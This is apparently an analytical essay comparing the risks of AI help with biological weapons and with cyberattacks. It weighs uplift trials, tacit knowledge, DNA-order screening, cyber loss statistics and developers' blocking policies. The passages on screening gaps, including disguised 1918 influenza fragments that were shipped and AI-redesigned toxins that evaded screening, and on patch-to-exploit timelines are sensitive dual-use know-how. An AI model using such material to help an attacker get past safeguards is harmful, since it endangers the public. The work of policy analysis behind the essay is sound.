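| Invented case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Testing | Release | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
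| Novice without a model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.012% |
| Novice with a model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.128% |
| Trained scientist without a model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Trained scientist with a model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |

The model makes the novice about eleven times as likely to succeed, but more than 998 in 1,000 of the novice's attempts still fail. It makes the trained scientist only about two and a half times as likely to succeed, but that is a gain of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.116 for the novice. The model therefore adds about 42 times as much risk when the scientist uses it. Physical obstacles offer much less protection against someone who can already do the physical work.

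Now suppose a hacker starts with the novice's chances at each of the five steps. Every step is digital, so a model might raise all five chances to 0.8, and the overall chance of success would rise from 0.012% to 33%. This is the strongest argument for treating hacking as the more urgent problem.

The multiplication assumes a single attempt. Real attackers can repeat a failed step, so the obstacles are weaker than they appear in the table.

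### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on the physical steps comes from a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. About half the participants could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to use.

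The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy through several rounds of growth), 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing these results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

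Even a modest gain matters if it applies at several steps. If the estimate of 1.4 held for all three physical steps in the table, the assisted novice's chance of success would rise from 0.128% to about 0.37%, or to 2.3% at the top of the interval. These figures only illustrate how quickly small gains compound, because nobody has measured the effect of models on testing or release.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. With the actual success rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also provided the laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to find, so the trial may overstate what novices can do alone.

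Other features of the study may have made the models look less useful than they can be. The models dated from mid-2025, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the age of the models mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice of materials on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 had then succeeded, or 21%, which pointed to clumsy hands. According to the notebooks, only 29 had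 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. (Those 29 may also have been the most able participants, so a typical novice might do worse.)

The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. These findings weaken any claim that the trial showed a lack of hands-on skill to be a permanent barrier, but they don't mean that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed.

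No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory pilots. One, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. In the other, with ten people, the results tended to favour the AI group. The newest uplift trial, in the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), again covered only written plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

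### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a lack of it has held back weapons programmes more than a lack of information or technology. Her main example is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, whose staff had to produce an anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia. They received detailed protocols and samples but took five years to produce the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years.

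These professionals had state funding and a finished design, so their difficulties are good evidence that instructions alone are not enough. The comparison with a terrorist group is less direct, because the Soviet plant had to make a military weapon on an industrial scale, whereas a contagious agent could spread without anyone producing it in bulk.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, also had a biological weapons programme, which Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the most extensive by any non-state group so far discovered. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level. Despite these resources, its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo in the early 1990s apparently harmed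 nobody. Turner and colleagues count ten failed attempts.

One of these attempts took place at the cult's building in the Kameido district in the summer of 1993. In one day, residents made 118 complaints about the smell, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Officials had checked the outside of the building the day before and found no obvious risk to health.

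Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, he expects it would have struggled to grow the bacteria and release them effectively. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed members of the cult. He contrasted the bacteria with the cult's nerve gas, which did kill people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that a trained person can follow the recipe in chemistry, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

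Bleek also blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may be less inept. This matters for AI because a model can't give people hands-on skill with bacteria but might help them catch a basic mistake. Aum had money, staff and persistence, and with a model's help its members might have learned much sooner that their approach was failing.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the tacit knowledge barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology because explosives fall on the recipe side of Danzig's distinction. The man is evidently Anders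 Breivik, who also recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek found no evidence that he ever obtained it.

### Ways around the laboratory

An attacker who lacks laboratory skill might hand the work to a robot, pay someone else to do it, or use a model to diagnose failed experiments.

Models have become very good at diagnosing failed experiments in written tests. The latest models described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts scored 22%. But novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28%. They evidently failed to use much of the models' knowledge, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, said that models often gave participants answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley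 points out that a novice has no way to recognise such errors. The gap between what models score alone and what novices score with their help may narrow, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle badly written questions better.

Robots could remove the need for trained lab workers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot. The robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In Active Site's trial, 45% of the internet group failed at the same kind of work. In other experiments, an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that correctly assembled pieces of DNA.

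Researchers carried out these demonstrations with equipment, supplies and people to fix problems. Chan and colleagues still conclude that AI mainly improves digital work and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They also know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers confirmed from start to finish that it worked.

People can outsource some laboratory work without any advance in robotics. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that customers can buy synthetic DNA and contract out parts of laboratory work, with chatbots helping to coordinate. However, any contractor might ask what the work is for. Someone who works in a secret laboratory instead avoids those questions but needs the skills to do the work.

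In the worked example, if robots or contractors raised the chances of success at production and testing from 0.1 to 0.5 each, the assisted novice's overall chance would rise from 0.128% to 3.2%. That is a larger increase than the one from the model's help with planning and acquisition.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can stop some attackers at the acquisition step. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical molecule.

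Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Screening of gene synthesis orders is mostly voluntary in the United States. Many large providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its screening protocol, but a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. A new federal policy covers federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Only Congress can extend the requirement to all buyers.

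A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make nucleic acid synthesis providers screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). California is considering a similar law. Britain published guidance for its providers in 2024, and the European Union and New Zealand also have initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen in order to sell in the US market.

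Tests have found large gaps in voluntary screening. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and that 36 had shipped them. The fragments were harmless as delivered, but the test showed that screening was unlikely to stop an order from a plausible customer.

AI may open another gap by redesigning a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that some screening software missed many redesigned toxins. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Updates can evidently fix much of this weakness, but they don't help if a provider never runs the software or ships a flagged order anyway.

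Better screening could offset most of a model's help. If it cut an assisted novice's chance at the acquisition step from 0.8 to 0.08, the novice's overall chance of success would fall from 0.128% to 0.013%, almost exactly the chance without a model.

### What still stops a hacker

Cyber attackers face obstacles too, although few are physical. The target may have patched its systems, or its security team may notice the intruder. An attacker who wants to damage a power station may need detailed knowledge of its particular equipment, and perhaps a copy to practise on. Someone demanding a ransom needs the victim to pay, and then has to move the money without getting caught.

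Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identifies seven typical attack chains and looks for the stages where these obstacles have traditionally demanded the most time, skill or money from attackers. A model that makes one of those stages much easier can let people carry out attacks they could not manage before, whereas speeding up an easy stage changes little because attackers could already complete it.

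The researchers found that existing tests neglected important stages of an attack, such as hiding from defenders and keeping access to a network after breaking in. They built 50 new challenges covering more of these stages, and concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely on their own to give attackers breakthrough abilities. Mythos has since completed simulated attacks on whole networks, so that conclusion is out of date, though a simulation can't show whether a victim would pay.

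The 33% in the worked example is therefore too high. If the chance of payment stayed at 0.2 and the model raised only the other four steps to 0.8 each, the chance of success would be about 8%. But a cyber attacker can try the same method on many companies. With 20 independent targets, the chance of at least one payment would be about 82%. A biological attacker who fails may need months to produce another batch.

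### Why the harder attack has the stricter rules

An AI developer's limited control over the steps to harm doesn't explain why its rules are stricter for biology than for cyber. One defence of the stricter rules is that the developer can't inspect laboratories or make DNA companies screen their orders, so it blocks the one step it controls, which is its model's advice. That is a reason to act even when most of the steps are outside its control, but it applies to cyber too. There the developer also controls only its own model, and the model can help with more of the steps.

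The defence also depends on how well other people guard their steps. In the worked example, blocking the model's help lowers a novice's chance of success by 0.116 percentage points. With the tenfold improvement in screening, the same block would lower it by only about 0.012 points. A developer that blocks a virologist's question is partly compensating for voluntary DNA screening, and a strong screening law would be a reason to relax the block. Cheap laboratory robots would strengthen the case for the block, because good advice would then be more likely to lead to a working weapon.

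Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather start with the other steps. She favours export controls, which force a secret programme to piece together equipment that may not fit, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She also opposes regulating a new technology before researchers have observed what scientists can do with it. Her evidence supports more work on those measures, but only governments can carry them out, and in the meantime an AI company has to decide what its model will answer. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

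The other defence is that a single success may be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that biological weapons worry him most because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist. The damage from one success strongly affects the result of the weighing formula. Suppose, as in the earlier biology example, that one request in a million comes from an attacker, the answer is worth $50 to everyone else and a successful attack costs $10 trillion. If one answer gave the attacker the whole 0.116 points of uplift, the expected harm would be $11,600 per request. The physical steps would have to be more than 200 times harder before the developer should answer.

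Now suppose the attack used a poison that didn't spread and caused $1 billion in harm. The expected harm would be $1.16 per request, and the developer should answer. All the biological attacks and attempts in START's database since 2011 involved toxins. The argument that one success may be enough therefore justifies strict rules for work on contagious agents, if the worst outbreak would be as bad as the example assumes. It gives much less support to blocking biology as a whole.

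Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about novices, who are also the people physical obstacles stop most reliably. In the worked example, a trained scientist gained far more from the model than a novice did, and Anthropic cited well-resourced attackers when it widened its biology block in June 2026. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement may matter more to a group that already has specialists and equipment. No published trial has measured how much a model helps such people in the laboratory.

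## The scale of the worst case and whether it can be reversed

The risk of a single biological attack can justify strict rules only if that attack could do enormous harm. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, far more than any known cyberattack. The financial difference is smaller, because cyberattacks cost billions of dollars every year and a large enough one could cost trillions.

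### Pandemics and deliberate attacks

The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI. That was roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population of about 1.8 billion. The same share of today's population would be 230 to 460 million, although antibiotics and intensive care would probably save many of them. COVID-19 was much less deadly. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including people who died because overwhelmed hospitals couldn't treat them.

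Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled the cost of a future pandemic in three scenarios (Lloyd's, 2024). The world would lose between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion in output over five years, with a probability-weighted average of $13.6 trillion. These figures do not include any value for the lives lost.

No deliberate biological attack has come close to this scale. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the toxins that recent attackers have preferred can't spread from person to person. The closest evidence about human-caused outbreaks is a probable accident. An influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, people have started one pandemic by mistake, though a mild one. That virus was already well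 adapted to humans, so the case is weak evidence that an attacker could design a worse one.

### The largest cyberattacks

The most costly cyberattacks have each caused losses of a few billion dollars. The Binance figure in the table comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*, and the others are widely cited estimates.

| Attack | Loss | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to $4 billion | Estimate by a risk-modelling company |
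| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | White House estimate |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | The parent company's costs in 2024 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Estimate by the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Value stolen, of which Binance froze $3 billion |

The WannaCry ransomware copied itself between Windows computers. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A month later, Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying did not give victims a way to recover their files.

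The other three attackers did not need self-spreading code. Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the US health system, so one ransomware attack left hospitals and pharmacies across the country unable to bill normally. Another attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover from making cars for about five weeks, which also hurt thousands of its suppliers and dealers. A group that the FBI linked to North Korea stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. That loss isn't directly comparable with a factory's lost output, because theft moves wealth instead of destroying it.

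Deaths are harder to count because a patient who dies during an attack was usually ill already. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Among patients who were in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by about 21% compared with the trend at other hospitals in the same state, a result just short of statistical significance. The rise was 36% when the comparison was with hospitals attacked later. The paper's final version reports 34% to 38%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

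ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* reports an estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals caused 42 to 67 additional in-hospital deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so it is unclear how much longer these patients would otherwise have lived. The estimate leaves out most younger patients and everyone outside the United States, but even a hundred times as many deaths would be less than 0.05% of the number COVID-19 caused in two years.

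A cyberattack could cost far more than any has so far. Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on banks' payment systems that stops customers from buying things and banks from lending to each other. The average loss was $3.5 trillion over five years. The most extreme was $16 trillion, which is more than the average loss from a pandemic in the companion study.

The payments scenario is much more speculative than the pandemic one, because pandemics have happened. According to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, several unprecedented attacks would have to hit independent systems at the same time. The British government had assessed an attack on a single financial network and saw only a remote chance of even that.

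### How harm spreads and what contains it

Contagion lets a small attack become a large one. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round produces about 1,000 new cases, and if each infects three, it produces about 59,000. A computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines) multiplies the same way and can finish a round in seconds, but it infects only machines with the flaw it was built to exploit. The WannaCry worm also had an accidental off switch, which no pathogen has. It tried to contact an unregistered web address, and when a British researcher noticed this and registered the address, most new infections stopped.

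Lloyd's also estimated that a worm spreading ransomware through companies worldwide could cost businesses almost $200 billion (*Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*). That is about 20 times the cost of NotPetya, but less than a thirtieth of the cost of Lloyd's mildest pandemic scenario.

Attackers can also cause widespread harm by breaking something that many organisations share. In October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they set some temperatures as high as 50 °C, the attack reached 700 sites, and another wave hit at least nine other European countries. Many of the shops had bought equipment from the same Danish supplier.

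Victim counts can be misleading in such cases. Hackers who breached Canvas, a teaching platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions, claimed to have data on 275 million people. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that public filings confirmed only about 18,400.

A third way for harm to grow is a chain of failures, as when a hospital loses its computers and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Spare capacity helps most with this kind of harm. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients an attacked hospital turned away, with no sign of extra deaths among their own patients. Those hospitals could help because their own systems still worked. If every hospital in a region were attacked at once, none nearby could take the patients, so ten simultaneous attacks could do much more than ten times the harm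 of one.

A worm can infect only the kinds of systems it was written for, and only those it can reach, so using diverse systems and keeping some disconnected limits the damage. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya with the help of one server in Ghana, which had reportedly survived because a power cut had taken it offline. People can also work by hand when computers fail. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers went to the substations and switched it back on within hours. Organisations that have let their manual procedures lapse would take longer to recover.

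These defences work less well against a new disease. Almost nobody may be immune to it, and the equivalent of disconnecting servers is keeping people apart. That can mean closing a country's schools, which is more disruptive than one company taking its servers offline for a week. Lloyd's expects much of a pandemic's economic cost to come from lockdowns and travel restrictions, so the measures that save lives also cause a large part of the loss.

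### What people can undo

Engineers can usually restore a damaged computer system if the attackers didn't reach the backups. Stryker, a medical equipment maker, was fully operational again 21 days after hackers wiped the devices on its network in March 2026. Patient numbers at the hospitals McGlave and colleagues studied returned to normal within two to three weeks. A small business may not survive a disruption that long. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that several small firms in one set of cases closed permanently.

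Recovery also depends on a limited supply of experts. Most of the 16 technology, insurance and security firms that Reuters surveyed saw sharp increases in breaches in October 2026. One Israeli firm turned away as many victims in a day as in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Damage that takes three weeks to repair in one company could take much longer if thousands of companies needed the same specialists.

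Nobody can reliably recover stolen information. People can change a password, but not their date of birth or medical history. In September 2026 the FBI began investigating a possible theft of 153 million North American driver's licences, which criminals could use to pass identity checks for years. Paying a ransom doesn't guarantee that the data will stay private. Change Healthcare's parent company paid $22 million, and a second group then threatened to release the same data.

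Leaked secrets can also make later attacks possible. WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until someone published it online. The agency could warn people about the flaw but couldn't take the exploit back, because anyone who had a copy could keep it. Stolen hacking tools resemble dangerous biological methods in this respect.

Hackers can cause physical damage that reinstalling software can't undo. Stuxnet, malware aimed at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. In a 2007 experiment, US government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator with commands sent over a network. In Australia in 2000, a former contractor used radio commands to release hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. If attackers destroyed the largest transformers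 in a power grid, replacements could take more than a year to arrive.

Even an attack on refrigerators can be dangerous. Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026) reported that prosecutors had linked the October attack to fires. Medical harm is often less visible. After the attack on Stryker, some hospitals temporarily lost a system that paramedics use to send heart readings before a patient arrives. Technicians can reconnect the system, but a patient treated too late may have permanent damage.

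People can sometimes contain a released pathogen. Health authorities stopped SARS in 2003, after about 8,000 cases, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This was possible because SARS patients mostly infected others after they became visibly ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often spread it before they had symptoms. An agent that doesn't spread between people is easier to contain but may still be hard to remove. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and did not declare the island safe until 1990.

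Death is irreversible in both fields, so the difference there is in how many people could die. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic events, which affect around a tenth of humanity but allow eventual recovery, from existential ones, which don't allow recovery. They class the 1918 influenza as catastrophic, along with cyberattacks that could cripple a country's finances or infrastructure. Society recovered from the influenza, though it killed tens of millions of people. A developer that gives extra weight to irreversible harm should apply that weight to deaths, leaked secrets and destroyed equipment in either field, but not to the disruption of a network that is later restored.

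### The break-even probability

Frequent moderate losses can add up to as much expected harm as a rare catastrophe. If cybercrime costs L each year and a biological catastrophe would cost C, the two expected harms are equal when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is

p = L / C

The result depends heavily on the estimate of L. Reported losses from internet crime in the United States were $20.877 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Fraud, such as fake investments, accounted for $17.7 billion of that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The remaining $3.2 billion is closer to what hacking safeguards could prevent.

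That remainder is certainly too low. The FBI recorded ransomware losses of only $32.3 million from more than 3,600 complaints, an average of less than $9,000 each. Security Point Break (2026) explains that many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. At the high end, a consumer group estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans at $148.2 billion, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

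The table compares these losses with those from a global pandemic. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying US losses by four gives a crude estimate of the world total.

| US cybercrime losses in a year | Crude world total | Break-even, $13.6 trillion pandemic | Break-even, $41.7 trillion pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.2 billion (FBI, without fraud) | $13 billion | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 3,300 |
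| $20.9 billion (FBI, all) | $84 billion | 1 in 160 | 1 in 500 |
| $148.2 billion (consumer group) | $593 billion | 1 in 23 | 1 in 70 |

In the middle row, cybercrime does more expected harm unless the yearly chance of a $13.6 trillion biological attack is above one in 160. If the pandemic also killed 15 million people and each death counted as a loss of $1 million (an arbitrary value), the total harm would be $28.6 trillion and the break-even probability would fall to about one in 340.

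Some estimates of cyber losses are so large that comparing expected harm stops being useful. Hinton (2026) reports in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* that the industry association Bitkom put Germany's yearly losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at €211 billion to €270.8 billion. Bitkom gave a range because fewer companies could tell whether an attack had succeeded. Germany produces about 4% of world output, so scaling up even the lower figure gives around €5 trillion a year worldwide. At that level, cybercrime would do more expected harm than a one-in-three yearly chance of the average pandemic. A forecast in Flash's *Εάν το κυβερνοέγκλημα ήταν χώρα, θα ήταν η τρίτη μεγαλύτερη οικονομία* puts global losses at $14 trillion by 2028. If that is a yearly figure, cybercrime would soon cost more than having a pandemic every year, which is hard to believe.

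The historical record can't show which side of the break-even point the world is on. Even if the chance of a deliberate pandemic had been one in 160 each year, there would have been an 80% chance of seeing none in the 35 years that START's terrorism database covers.

An AI developer also needs to know how much its model adds to each kind of harm. Suppose a model raised the $84 billion by 10%, or $8.4 billion a year. Adding a 1-in-1,600 chance per year of a $13.6 trillion pandemic would do the same expected harm. A developer that lets its model help with ordinary hacking but not with contagious agents is implicitly betting that the added biological risk would be larger than the added cyber risk, or that defenders gain enough from the cyber help to make up for the losses.

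### Disputes over the two tails

People who think the risk of a biological catastrophe is overstated can point to failed weapons programmes and the lack of any deliberate pandemic. They can add that an attacker can't easily tell whether a new virus spreads well between people without infecting people. Most groups also have little reason to start an outbreak that would reach their own supporters. This last argument applies less to apocalyptic cults such as Aum Shinrikyo, but there are few such groups.

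Their best argument is that using the cost of a full pandemic for every successful release exaggerates the harm, because some releases may die out or stay small, as SARS did. Suppose 90% of releases cost $1 billion, 9% cost $100 billion and 1% cost $13.6 trillion. The average is $146 billion, about a ninetieth of the worst case. Using this average in the earlier biology example would cut the expected harm from $10,000 to $146 per request. The developer should still block when the answer is worth $50, but a threefold error in the estimates would now be enough to change the decision.

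The 1% of very large outbreaks accounts for $136 billion of that average. So the sceptics have to show that large outbreaks are extremely unlikely, and evidence about small failed attacks can't do this.

People who think cyber tail risk is understated distrust the loss records for similar reasons. Hinton reports that half of insurance claims by large companies exceeded about $283,000, while the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. If the claims follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for losses with a few very large values, the average is about $3.3 million, or 12 times the typical claim. Insurance records may also miss the largest attacks, because insurers rewrote their exclusions for state-backed attacks after NotPetya. (Hinton's figure of losses up to 140 times the top claims comes from Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers.)

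The past may also be a poor guide because attackers are getting better tools. Many of the firms in the Reuters survey estimated that breaches rose by 30% to 100% in October. European governments took websites offline that month after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. An attacker who found such flaws first could hit thousands of organisations before any of them could react.

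More attacks don't necessarily make the worst case worse. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that total incidents at the security company Rapid7 rose by 41% but critical ones stayed level. Two other firms saw no rise. Stevenson found that ransomware increased in 2026, while published reports of data breaches fell by 16% in the first half of the year. A security executive told him it was a bad year but "not necessarily a more sophisticated one".

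If the worst cyberattacks could do more damage than assumed, the case for blocking hacking requests would be stronger, but much more so for some requests than for others. Help with self-spreading code, payment networks or power-grid controls could contribute to a trillion-dollar loss. Help with a flaw in one company's website almost never could, so the worst case has little bearing on whether a model should provide it.

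## What the same help is worth to defenders

When a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's owner can usually have it fixed, and intruders can no longer exploit it against users who install the fix. This is the strongest argument for more lenient safeguards in cyber. In biology, learning how to make a virus more dangerous does not by itself make anyone safer.

The argument is stronger for some cyber requests than for others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that attackers and defenders both search for vulnerabilities and practise breaking in, but that rewriting code to remove flaws is not an offensive act. A model that repairs code therefore helps attackers very little. A list of unrepaired flaws, however, is useful to both sides until someone acts on it.

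### The race between patch and exploit

Before users are safe from a flaw, someone has to discover it and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. An attacker can outpace defenders at any of these stages.

Attackers may find a flaw before defenders know about it, which makes it a zero-day. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix came out in November 2026. AI may also lead several people to the same flaw. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen a number of bugs found with AI tools and then found again by someone else. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team now plans to release fixes more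 often instead of saving them up.

A report can also leak. By convention, researchers keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. In October 2026, a research firm's details of a serious PHP flaw leaked before the agreed date, and in November the same firm's details of a Java flaw also leaked early. The Java developers released a fix that afternoon, but Hackaday explains that users have to replace Java everywhere they run it, including packaged copies that ordinary scanners don't check.

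A patch helps attackers who had missed the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research from 2017 in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. In November 2026, Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

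Attackers have become much faster at exploiting vulnerabilities. The average time between a patch and the first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, so exploitation in 2025 began, on average, about a week before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents the latest figure as evidence that attackers routinely act before a fix exists.

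The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few long-running zero-days can pull it well below zero. Most flaws are never known to be exploited. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, about 200 were on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

It is harder to say how long defenders take. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug found by Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Installing a patch usually takes longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of their vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. If an attacker needs three weeks to build an exploit from the patch, at least half of those vulnerabilities stay open for about another 34 days, or 54 if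 a model builds the exploit in a day.

The case for letting AI help write exploits is weak once a patch is out, because defenders already have the fix while attackers still have to build an exploit. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation while allowing much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. The block does hurt defenders, since a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a reported flaw is real, and maintainers don't get enough of it.

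### What AI has found and what people have fixed

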